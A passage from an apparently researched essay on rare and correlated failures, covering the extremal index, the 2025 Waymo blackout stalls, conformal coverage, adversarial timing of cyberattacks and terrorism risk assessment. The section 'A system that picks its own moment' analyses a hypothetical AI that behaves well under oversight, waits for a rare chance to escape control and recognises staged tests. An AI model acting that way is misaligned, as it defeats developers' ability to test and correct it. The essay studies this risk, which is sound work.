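| 100 rounds | 47.1% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 rounds | 9.6% | 10 |

Clustering has a large effect only when a bad spell lasts long enough for several failures. A short spell, such as one of ten rounds, usually ends before anything fails.

### The extremal index

If failures come in clusters of ten, 10,000 rounds with one expected failure contain only a tenth of an expected cluster. Statisticians who study floods and market crashes use this idea to correct the formula. They call a value extreme if it exceeds a high threshold, which corresponds to a failure here. For many sequences,

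P(no failure in T rounds) ≈ (1 − p)^(θT),

where θ, the *extremal index*, lies between 0 and 1. The statistician Ross Leadbetter made the idea precise, and Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, review the theory. If θ is 1, the chance of survival is the same as for independent rounds. If θ is smaller, the average cluster usually contains 1/θ failures.

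To estimate θ, an analyst can split a long record into blocks, each longer than a typical cluster, and divide the number of blocks that contain a failure by the total number of failures. In the daily model, 100 days contain an average of ten failures, and failures occur on an average of one of those days, so θ is 0.1. The corrected formula gives a 90.5% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, and the exact figure is 90.4%.

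Correlated conditions don't always make extremes cluster. For example, a quantity's deviation from normal might each day be 90% of the previous day's deviation plus a random shock. If the shocks follow a bell curve, θ is 1 in the limit of very high thresholds, even though neighbouring days are strongly correlated. If the shocks follow Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, θ is 1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34, and extremes come in clusters of about three. Heavy-tailed shocks often push the quantity far above the threshold, so it may still be above it the next day. With bell-curve shocks, extreme values barely exceed a very high threshold, and the quantity usually falls below it the next day.

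The correction works for rare failures if bad spells are as likely next year as they were last year, rounds far apart are almost independent, and each bad spell is much shorter than the run of T rounds. Spells of 10,000 rounds are too long for a run of 10,000 rounds. With θ = 0.01, the corrected formula gives a 1% chance of failure, but a run that starts partway through one spell ends in another, so the true chance is about 2%.

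The correction fails completely if the new conditions persist. Suppose each day has a 1% chance of bringing bad conditions that never end. The chance of any failure in the first ten days is still about 9.6%. But after a year, there is a 97% chance that the bad conditions have begun, in which case the system fails about ten times a day. Someone using the original model's average rate would expect one failure every ten days. The correction also fails when the failure rate is fixed but unknown, because the effect of that rate never fades.

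θ also can't correct a wrong value of p. A tester who watches the original system for 30 days has a 74% chance of seeing no bad day. If so, the tester would estimate p as zero, and the formula would predict certain survival whatever the value of θ. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) lets θ vary over time, which suits seasonal dangers such as frost, but analysts can't estimate how failures cluster in conditions they have never observed.

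Even a correct θ does not show how much cluster sizes vary. An average of ten failures per cluster could mean that every cluster contains ten, or that nine clusters in ten contain one failure and the tenth contains 91. The chance of survival is the same, but the second pattern is much worse for an operator who can cope with only 20 failures at once. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) constructs sequences whose average cluster size is infinite, which makes θ zero. It also mentions a counterexample in which 1/θ is not the average cluster size.

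### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote human assistant that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the procedure had worked during smaller outages. This time, so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

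Waymo (2026) later gave details to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended service. During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

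The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called it 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

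SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo also points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. We therefore can't divide the 1,593 stops by 7,000 to get a failure rate per dark signal.

When cars share a pool of assistants, a modest rise in requests can cause long delays, even if no car gets worse at driving. About 70 assistants are on duty at a time for Waymo's whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, and the fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes a minute to answer. If the cars send 60 requests a minute, hardly any of them wait. At 80 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a car that asks for help waits more than four minutes.

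CBS News blames the loss of 5G coverage, which Waymo's filing doesn't mention. Some cars may well have lost their connection, but a surge of requests can come only from cars that are still connected.

Waymo had learned from the smaller outages how often a car gets stuck at a dark signal when few other cars need help. That rate underestimated how often cars would get stuck on an evening when hundreds needed the same assistants, and an extremal index estimated from the smaller outages wouldn't have corrected the error.

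Waymo says it now has alerts for a sudden rise in such requests and can mark a blacked-out area so that cars ask less often. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. He has a good case, because an earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut phone coverage at once, and a fix for power cuts might not help with the last two.

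Operators can do more about a change they see coming, such as a storm, than about one that gives no warning, such as a substation fire or an earthquake. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked a storm, reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service. Floods still disabled one car, and a second car blocked a junction, but fewer cars were on the road.

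### Average and conditional guarantees

At a city hearing about the power cut, a Waymo manager cited data showing that the company's cars had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. That figure could be correct and the city's complaints could still be justified, because good results on ordinary days can outweigh one bad evening in an average.

The same problem affects formal guarantees. *Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. The analyst takes cases with known answers, measures how far off the model was on each, and makes the sets just large enough to have covered, say, 90% of them. If the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, the new set contains the truth with at least 90% probability. This guarantee is of *marginal coverage*, an average over all the cases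 that might arise. The method doesn't guarantee *conditional coverage*, which would be 90% for every kind of case.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients, overall coverage is 90.5% and the guarantee holds, but 20% of the errors affect black patients. In a test on skin lesion images, the sets covered ordinary moles more often than promised and every other class, including melanoma, less often. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) warns that marginal guarantees can "mask severe local failures".

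In the daily model, the bad days are like the smaller group of patients, with a failure rate 100 times the average.

When conditions drift, the cases are no longer exchangeable and even the marginal guarantee can fail. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced *adaptive conformal inference*, which controls the long-run share of errors on any sequence of data. In a common version, a threshold q sets the size of the next prediction set, and the method updates it after every round:

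q_(t+1) = q_t + η(e_t − α).

Here e_t is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and η is the step size. A miss makes the next set larger, and a hit makes it slightly smaller. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) restate the guarantee in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. If the model's error on any case lies between 0 and B, and q starts in that range, the number of misses in T rounds differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η.

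With α at 10%, B at 1 and η at 0.05, the largest possible difference is 21, so 10,000 rounds will contain between 979 and 1,021 misses, whatever happens. But many of those misses can still occur close together. If the model makes no errors for a long time, q sinks to about zero. If conditions then change so abruptly that every error is as large as possible, each miss raises q by only 0.045. The method can then miss up to 23 times in a row before its sets are large enough, without violating the long-run guarantee.

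A larger step shortens such a burst, but it also makes the sets fluctuate more when conditions are stable. Gui and colleagues show that some of this drawback is unavoidable. Even an ideal method with exactly a 10% chance of a miss in every round would typically miss about 30 more or fewer times than the expected 1,000, by chance. To guarantee a difference of at most 21, a method has to counteract luck, for example by making its sets too small after a run of hits. They prove that a limit on the difference does little harm if it grows at least as fast as √T. With a tighter limit, the method's deviations from the right coverage in each round must add up faster. So a method can have a better long-run record than the ideal one because its individual predictions are less well calibrated.

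Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a long-run average also rules out very little. A forecaster who gives a temperature range of −100 to 100 °C nine days out of ten and an impossible range on the tenth is right exactly 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues instead measure the gap between the target and the chance of coverage in each round, given the past, and add up these gaps. Their method updates its calibration data when it detects drift. If the data points are independent, the total gap is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee, for both sudden and gradual change.

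No detector can react to an unannounced change until it has some results from the new conditions, so it can't protect the first rounds after the change. The measure also averages over the cases that might arrive in a given round, so one group of patients could still suffer most of the errors.

### Retraining when the stakes are low

If errors in new conditions do little harm, it may be enough to let the system make them and learn. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has applied this idea to AI safety. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if any small group of decisions matters little, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. In such situations, developers can train an AI system on the inputs that actually arise instead of anticipating every dangerous one. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new data corrects it.

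Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if all later decisions are good. Let k be the delay, measured as the number of decisions between an event and the first decision by a system trained on it. Christiano's goal is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always acts as people intend, to be at most proportional to

ρ × k × √T.

The argument begins by splitting the total loss into the contributions of single decisions. It starts with a history in which every decision is good, then replaces these decisions one at a time, from the first onward, with those the AI actually made. Each replacement increases the loss by at most ρ, and the changes add up to the total loss. A system that does well on each input as it arrives therefore does well overall.

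The √T comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system adjusts itself after every decision. If the loss function is convex and feedback arrives after one decision, small adjustments ensure that the total loss over T decisions exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most a constant multiple of √T. The limit on the average extra loss per decision therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even if they aren't independent.

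The bound is a plausible conjecture for neural networks, not a theorem, because their loss functions aren't convex. The argument also assumes that someone can score each decision correctly, which may be impossible if the decision's effects take years to appear. Christiano accepts that things could still go badly wrong in thousands of small steps if people don't understand what the systems are doing.

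A long delay makes the bound much weaker. The total loss can't exceed ρT anyway, so ignoring constant factors, the bound is useful only when T is greater than k². With 1,000 decisions a day and a delay of one day, that takes a million decisions, or nearly three years. With a delay of one hour, it takes less than two days.

The delay also sets a limit on the damage from a single burst. Suppose bad conditions arrive and stay, the system fails in 1% of rounds, and retraining removes the weakness. With 1,000 rounds a day, the system will fail about ten times if retraining takes a day and 70 times if it takes a week. The damage can't exceed about ρk. If the bad conditions last only one day, retraining that takes a day can help only with the next burst. Stopping the system may be quicker. Waymo suspended its service within an hour of the surge in requests, without waiting for new software.

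Because k counts decisions rather than hours, the worst burst grows with the size of the fleet. A thousand cars make as many decisions in one minute as one car makes in nearly 17 hours. A company that doubles its fleet has to halve its retraining time to keep the possible damage the same.

The argument does not cover irreversible bursts. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true if single errors are recoverable but k of them together are not. A few stalled cars are a nuisance, but several thousand could cut off every hospital in a city. A burst could also destroy the ability to retrain, and Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their training or seize control of resources.

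Christiano has also described how such a burst might happen, in a scenario he calls a *correlated automation failure*. Society depends so heavily on AI systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then puts a few systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they fail. Their failures change the conditions other systems run in, so more fail, and frightened people make further mistakes. In his version, some of the systems also seek power and stop cooperating once nobody can correct them, but failures could spread even if no system sought power.

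Christiano attaches no probability to this scenario, and the power cut in San Francisco is only weak evidence for it. But part of the mechanism was visible there. The stalled cars added to the congestion, which could make other cars stop, and they delayed firefighters heading to the fire that had caused the outage. Waymo could take its cars off the road because San Francisco could manage without them for a night. Suspending the service would be much harder in a city that relied on driverless cars for most of its transport.

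## Adversaries who choose when to strike

An opponent can pick the most damaging time to strike, whereas the fire that darkened San Francisco's traffic lights could have broken out on any evening. An opponent can also look for the inputs that a system handles worst.

Frost and shared bugs can link failures without changing the average failure rate, but an opponent raises that rate. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 always makes a system fail and the others never do. If users send inputs at random, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 rounds is 63.2%, as in the running example. Someone who knows one of the bad inputs can make the system fail in the first round and keep sending that input until the operator fixes the fault. If the system runs for 1,000 rounds a day and a repair takes a day, an attacker who uses every round causes 1,000 failures before the repair, while random users would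 cause about one failure every ten days.

The limits on linked failures give no protection here because they assume random use, and the attacker's inputs aren't random. The attacker has a 100% chance of causing a failure in the first round, compared with p, or 1 in 10,000, under random use.

### What the attacker can learn

Most attackers have to search for a bad input, and the harm they do depends on whether they can learn from each attempt. Suppose exactly one of a system's 10,000 possible inputs causes a failure, and at the start each input is equally likely to be the bad one. The table shows what happens over 10,000 rounds if nobody fixes the fault.

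| Source of the inputs | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random users | 63.2% | 1 |
| A list fixed in advance, with every input once | 100% | 1 |
| An adaptive adversary | 100% | about 5,000 |
| An attacker who already knows the bad input | 100% | 10,000 |

The attacker with the fixed list is certain to hit the bad input exactly once. An attacker whose list repeats one input 10,000 times has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 10,000 failures. Every fixed list of 10,000 entries causes one failure on average, because each entry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the bad input. Fixed lists therefore stay within the limits on linked failures.

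An *adaptive adversary* uses what has happened so far to choose the next input or the moment of attack. Here, it tries each input in turn until one causes a failure, which takes about 5,000 rounds on average. It then sends that input in every remaining round, so the conditional failure rate after the first failure is 1.

This advantage disappears if the weak spot keeps moving. If a new bad input were drawn secretly and at random for each round, the attacker could learn nothing from past failures, and no strategy would do better than random use. This is a good reason to vary security patrol routes. Software bugs, however, usually stay in place until someone removes them.

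An attacker who has a copy of the system can use it to search for an attack that works. The operator then sees no failed attempts before the first successful attack.

### Choosing the moment

Some attackers can choose the moment but not the input. A journalist who wants to film the self-driving car making a mistake can't make the roads icy, but she can book rides only on icy mornings. The failure rate on her rides is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Timing doesn't help a thief with a copied key get in, because the key works every night, but the thief can wait for a night when the safe is full.

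Experiments on AI systems that learn by trial and error show how much timing can matter. In 2017, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues disturbed what trained agents saw as the agents played video games. Disturbing a minority of well-chosen time steps lowered the agents' scores about as much as disturbing every step. Other researchers later found that a handful of disturbances could sometimes ruin a whole run. In a game like table tennis, the position of the bat matters only when the ball arrives, so an attacker can ignore the other moments. These experiments were simulations, and the attacker had unusually good access to the agent, but they show why an error rate averaged over all time steps can hide a serious weakness.

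### When it pays to wait

Attackers often lose their weapon by using it, because the victim notices the attack and repairs the weakness. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when someone with a secret way into a rival's computers should use it. They call it a resource, and their model describes the decision with four quantities:

- The *stakes* are what a successful use would be worth now. The attacker knows the present stakes and how often each level occurs, but not what next year will bring.
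- *Stealth*, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone.
- The *threshold* is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will use it.

Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average stakes when they do. A discount factor, w, makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now. The value of holding the resource, V, is then

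V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

The first term covers years in which the attacker strikes, gains G and keeps the resource with probability S. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = qG ÷ [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by setting each year's stakes with the roll of a fair die. If persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.9, an attacker who waits for stakes of 3 or more has a q of 2/3 and a G of 4.5, so V is 3 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 5.77.

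| Threshold | Chance that the stakes reach it in a year | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 2.94 |

A threshold of 3 is narrowly the best. Using the resource lowers the chance of still having it next year from P to S, which reduces the attacker's expected future gains by w(P − S)V. In the example, this loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 ≈ 2.08, which is slightly more than stakes of 2 would bring in but less than stakes of 3 would.

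The same expression explains the three conditions that, according to Axelrod and Iliev, favor waiting. Low stealth and high persistence both widen the gap between P and S. If stealth in the example rose to 0.8 to match persistence, striking would not reduce future gains, so the attacker should strike every year. If stealth is always half of persistence, an attacker with a persistence of 0.1 should strike whatever the stakes, while one with a persistence of 1 should wait until the stakes reach 4.

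The third condition is that a few rare events carry very large stakes, because the resource is then worth far more than an ordinary year's gain. If the faces of the die read 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold moves from the third face to the fourth. If the stakes never change, waiting has no benefit. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who profit from stolen credit card details and should use a weakness as soon as they can, for as long as they can.

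Persistence can be high in practice. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, others independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in Chrome and Firefox. If rediscovery were the only danger, persistence would be 98–99% a year. The true figure is probably lower, since a routine update can fix a flaw the defenders didn't know about.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call the model an excellent start but find its stakes too vague to use. They argue that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political climate. They also object that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. Finally, they say the model leaves out what attackers lose when their victims find out, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany discovered the alleged bugging of Angela Merkel's phone.

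The missing losses are a defect, and including them makes waiting more attractive. In the die example, the best threshold rises from 3 to 4 if each use that gives the attacker away carries a loss of 4. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that whether the stakes depend on the past matters most over short periods. A crisis this week makes a crisis next week likely, but it may have little effect on the chance of one the year after next.

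In Paulson and Griffin's own model, the gains and losses are functions of time. They prove that if both stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should strike either at once or never. This agrees with Axelrod and Iliev's result for constant stakes. When Paulson and Griffin let the gains vary randomly, large swings favoured early strikes and small swings favoured late ones. But they picked the best moment after seeing each simulated path to its end, which no attacker can do.

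The historical evidence doesn't show which model is better. Both pairs of researchers apply their models to Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Axelrod and Iliev explain its early use by its low persistence, its good stealth and the high stakes. Paulson and Griffin also conclude that immediate use was best, but they chose the numbers for the gains and losses themselves.

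### Quiet years

An attacker who waits for the best moment can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a hostile government has secretly found a weakness in a power grid. Using it is worth 1 in an ordinary year and 100 in a crisis, which comes in 1 year out of 50. Persistence, stealth and the discount factor are the same as in the die example. Using the weakness every year is worth 4.7 and waiting for a crisis is worth 7.0, so the government should wait. But it will probably never strike, because there is only a 9% chance that a crisis comes before the weakness disappears. In the other 91% of cases, the grid's operator removes the weakness without learning that anyone had found it.

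Suppose the weakness is permanent and the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a hostile government knows about it and would use it in a crisis. Twenty years without a crisis or an attack leave this chance at 10%, since an attacker would have waited anyway. The taxi company also started with a 10% chance that it had a bug, but it could almost rule the bug out after 10,000 clean trips because the bug would have struck at random. The grid's average risk from such an attack is 0.2% a year, but in a crisis the risk is 10%, however many ordinary days the grid has survived.

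### The dispute over terrorism risk

The same problem has divided experts on terrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, intended to guide spending on biodefence. Its analysts used *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method developed for accidents at nuclear power plants. They split possible attacks into steps, such as the choice of a target, and experts estimated the probability of each possible outcome at each step. The analysts then multiplied the probabilities of the outcomes in a scenario to get the probability of the whole scenario.

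At the department's request, independent scientists reviewed the work, and their report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised its mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and modelling of terrorists. Five members of the review committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), set out the last point in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They object that the experts had assessed terrorists' decisions as though they were earthquakes or engineering failures. They argue that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the same method would have multiplied a small probability for the target by a small probability for the weapon and made the danger appear insignificant. Terrorists select the option that best serves their aims rather than choosing at random.

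Attackers respond to defences, and this is a better argument than the example from 2001. The example proves less than it seems to because any scenario described in enough detail has a low probability. A risk assessment adds up many scenarios, so the total probability need not be small.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises the formula behind several American methods for deciding what to protect. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the resulting loss. Cox objects that a change in vulnerability can alter the threat.

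Suppose that an attack on target A would cause a loss of 100 and an attack on target B a loss of 80. Experts expect one attack and put the chance that it hits A at 90%. The defender can either make A impregnable or buy medical supplies that cut the loss from any attack by 40%. If the 90% held whatever the defender did, the expected loss would be 8 with A protected and about 59 with the supplies. But attackers who see that A is impregnable will attack B instead and cause a loss of 80, whereas the most they can cause with the supplies in place is 60. The 90% estimate may have been right when the experts made it, but protecting A would make it wrong.

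Cox's alternative is a two-level model, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. The National Research Council's committee similarly wanted the probability of each terrorist decision to be an output of the analysis rather than an input.

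In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assume attackers know which plan will do the most damage. It argued that terrorists are unlikely to know this, because even the US government can't always predict the consequences of a biological attack. The department had also run a simpler analysis in parallel, which confirmed 75–80% of its priorities.

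Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defend probabilistic risk assessment on more general grounds in a note that DHS (2008) commissioned and attached to its reply. They argue that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, and that those for terrorism also depend on current defences. Analysts can start from today's defences and reassess the probabilities when the defences change. They also polled seven experts about the method in general, because some may not have known the 2006 assessment. Five agreed that the method was useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about using it alone but wanted to supplement rather than replace it.

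Reassessment is the right remedy, but proposing it means accepting most of the critics' case. In the example, an analyst who reassesses the threat before deciding whether to protect A has to work out that the attackers would turn to B, as in Cox's models. The 2006 assessment was supposed to guide investment, but probabilities based on today's defences can help only to rank today's dangers, not to choose which new defence to buy.

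The department's point about what attackers know is still valid. Terrorists who wrongly believe that an attack on B would cause a loss of 120 will choose B even if A is undefended. A defender who plans for an all-knowing attacker is therefore estimating the worst possible loss rather than the likely one.

Attackers can respond to the estimates as well as to the defences. If a government publishes a low probability of an attack on B, terrorists can infer that B is poorly guarded and may attack it for that reason. A high estimate may lead to more guards at B and so prevent an attack, which means that publishing either estimate can make it less accurate.

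### Small decisions that go wrong together

Decisions can also fail together at a bad moment without an outside attacker. Christiano's low-stakes argument excludes AI systems that can do irreversible harm. For those systems, he hoped that developers could train models to stay well away from anything catastrophic while accepting a small share of ordinary mistakes. In an online discussion of his research, Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, doubted that this was compatible with using AI for something as ambitious as preventing nuclear war.

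Taylor argued that people can divide a large task into small decisions and use methods such as voting so that a few random bad decisions do no harm. But the bad decisions may be correlated, and she thought they probably would be if the AI's understanding of the world is wrong. In that case, developers couldn't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate problem, because it would be part of all the system's reasoning.

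The shared shock made ten or more failures 900 times as likely as with independent rounds. In the same way, one false belief can ruin a plan that would survive a few random mistakes.

Christiano agreed that the risk of catastrophe can't be split off and said that he had spoken carelessly. A related objection was that the harm from one decision can depend on the others. In programming, for instance, a single wrong character can break an otherwise correct program. Christiano replied that his proposals tend to leave such problems to the overseer, the person or system that evaluates the AI's decisions. He added that any decision-maker has similar difficulties, so the criticism matters only if some rival AI would handle them better.

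That is a reasonable answer to the question of whether a safe AI could compete with an unsafe one, but it doesn't make the correlated errors rarer. The overseer helps only if it can see what the AI has misunderstood. If the overseer has the same false belief, it will approve the bad decisions.

### A system that picks its own moment

In the same discussion, Christiano described a harder problem. When conditions change, a model might fail by deciding that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it. Some researchers worry about a more deliberate version, in which an AI system behaves well while its developers can stop it and acts on a hidden aim once they can't. This is a hypothesis about what future systems might do.

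Axelrod and Iliev's conditions suggest why such a system might wait. Its stealth would be low, because developers who caught it would retrain it or switch it off. Its persistence would be high if ordinary training left the hidden aim alone. And a rare chance to escape control for good could be worth far more than anything it could gain on a normal day. Under these conditions, the system would have a reason to pass up small opportunities, and its record would look excellent while it waited.

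Developers also could not simply test for the danger. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as the most fundamental problem in controlling what AI systems want, because the systems have to reject catastrophic options that nobody can safely offer them as a test. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but the system might recognise that it is fake.

The case against the hypothesis is that the system would need a lasting aim that conflicts with its developers' wishes, the ability to tell a real opportunity from a staged one, and enough restraint to wait, all at once. Training that rewards good behaviour might never produce such an aim. The aim might also be short-lived. If developers replace their models every few months and each new model has different aims, a system that waits will probably lose its chance. The reasoning that would otherwise lead it to wait would then lead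 it to act early, even when the stakes are low, and developers might catch its first clumsy attempts.

A system that waits for a real opportunity must also avoid acting on a staged one. If it mistook 1 staged opportunity in 10,000 for a real one, and its mistakes were independent, 10,000 tests would have a 63.2% chance of exposing it. Very similar tests would have a lower chance, because a system that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest. We would expect a clean result from a system with no hidden aim, but also from one that recognised every test. Researchers would need evidence from inside the system to tell the two apart, and *Giving AIs safe motivations* discusses tools for understanding an AI's internal reasoning as well as tools for studying its behaviour.

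## Risk bounds that do not need independence

If the probability of failure in each round is at most p, whatever has happened before and whatever input comes next, then the probability of at least one failure in n rounds is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. This holds even when the rounds depend on one another or an adversary chooses the inputs. An average failure rate of p doesn't guarantee this, because an adversary can choose inputs on which the system does worse than average. However, a limit that holds in every round is much harder to establish than an average.

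### A limit on every conditional rate

Suppose the conditional failure rate, h_t, is at most p in every round after every possible history. Then

P(at least one failure in T rounds) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^T.

The proof starts from the exact chance of surviving all T rounds, (1 − λ_1) × … × (1 − λ_T), where λ_t is the chance that round t fails when no earlier round has. Each λ_t is an average of h_t over the histories with no failure so far. Since h_t is never more than p, λ_t is at most p too. Every factor in the product is then at least 1 − p, so the chance of survival is at least (1 − p)^T.

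The proof also covers an adaptive adversary, provided that the limit holds whatever the adversary knows and does. For example, if a door's four-digit code changes at random after every attempt, an intruder has a 1 in 10,000 chance on each attempt, whatever codes have failed before. The probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is then 63.2%, and no strategy can improve on that. The limit does not hold if the code never changes, because each wrong guess rules out a code and so raises the chance of success on the next attempt, given the earlier failures.

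The proof uses only the histories without a failure. If the limit also holds after failures, it bounds the total number of failures. We can model each round by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with the round failing if the number is below h_t. Because h_t is at most p, every round that fails would also fail with p as the threshold. The count therefore never exceeds that of independent rounds with failure rate p, and the chance of ten or more failures in the running example is at most 1 in 9 million.

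The premise is hard to establish. In the icy city, p would have to be 1 in 100, the car's failure rate on ice, so the bound for 10,000 trips would be practically 100%. A design can sometimes guarantee a limit, as the changing code does, but that guarantee holds only if the codes are really unpredictable.

Doubt about the premise adds directly to the risk. If there is a chance of at most δ that the limit fails at some point in the run, the bound becomes

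1 − (1 − p)^T + δ.

Suppose engineers argue that a system's conditional rate never exceeds 1 in a billion, and their argument has a 1% chance of being wrong. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1.001%. Lowering the rate to 1 in a trillion would barely reduce that bound, but having a second team check the argument might reduce it substantially.

### Adding up the rates

The union bound is weaker but requires less knowledge. When the rates are unequal, it limits the chance of at least one failure to

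p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T,

where p_t is the plain chance that round t fails. If the rates add up to 1%, the formula for independent rounds gives 0.995%, so at levels of risk that anyone would accept, the simpler bound loses almost nothing. The p_t still have to be right for the conditions that arise, including any inputs that an adversary picks.

The sum of the rates also determines whether a system can last forever. Suppose no round is certain to fail. If the sum of the λ_t is infinite, the system will eventually fail, because its chance of surviving T rounds is at most e^(−(λ_1 + … + λ_T)). If the sum is finite, the system has a positive chance of lasting forever, because the rates after some round add up to less than 1/2. The system has a positive chance of surviving through that round, and if it does, it survives all later rounds with probability at least 1/2.

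The chance of long-run survival can fall to zero even when the rate λ_t shrinks towards zero. If λ_t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of surviving T rounds is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero as T grows. If λ_t is 1/(t + 1)², the chance is (T + 2)/(2T + 2), which never drops below one half.

For any real lifetime, only the sum of the risks up to its end matters. A yearly risk of 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on has an infinite sum, so disaster is eventually certain. But the chance of disaster would take around 10^30 years to reach one half.

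Participants in an online discussion argued about this condition for an AI system that rewrites its own code a billion times. One pointed out that if the risk is 1% at the first rewrite, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on, the total stays below 2%. Another asked why the risk would fall so fast, since that would seem to require a great deal of time and outside help between rewrites. The question matters because safety requires a finite sum, but this condition doesn't show how to make the risks fall fast enough to meet it.

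### Keeping quality above zero

The same discussion produced two suggestions for meeting the condition. One was for each version of the AI to prove, from the same axioms, that its successor is safe. All the proofs are sound if the axioms are. Unsound axioms could make any of the proofs worthless, but every rewrite shares that one risk, so it doesn't compound over a billion rewrites.

The other suggestion came from the theory of *martingales*, which are random processes whose expected next value always equals their present value. Imagine a civilisation that controls a share X_t of the universe's resources, between 0 and 1. If the share ever reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose the civilisation finds a strategy under which its expected share next year is always at least its present share, given everything it knows. The share can't exceed 1, and it is 0 after ruin, so

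P(no ruin by year t) ≥ average of X_t ≥ X_0.

A civilisation that starts with 90% of the resources therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever being ruined, even if every year brings new dangers. For an AI system, X_t would be some measure of quality that reaches zero only in a catastrophe.

This premise rules out a steady risk. If quality has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping to zero in every round, it has to rise by about 0.01% in each round without a drop to keep its expected value constant. Starting from 0.9, it would reach the maximum of 1 after about 1,050 rounds, and the risk would then have to stop because quality couldn't rise any further.

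A critic in the discussion objected that the argument restates the goal, a positive chance of never failing, without showing how to reach it. The reply was that restating a problem can help people find solutions. For example, a system might take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. Another participant asked where the guarantee for each step would come from, since a change of context can invalidate statistical tests. Nobody answered this question or proposed a measure of quality that developers could use.

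### Mistake bounds

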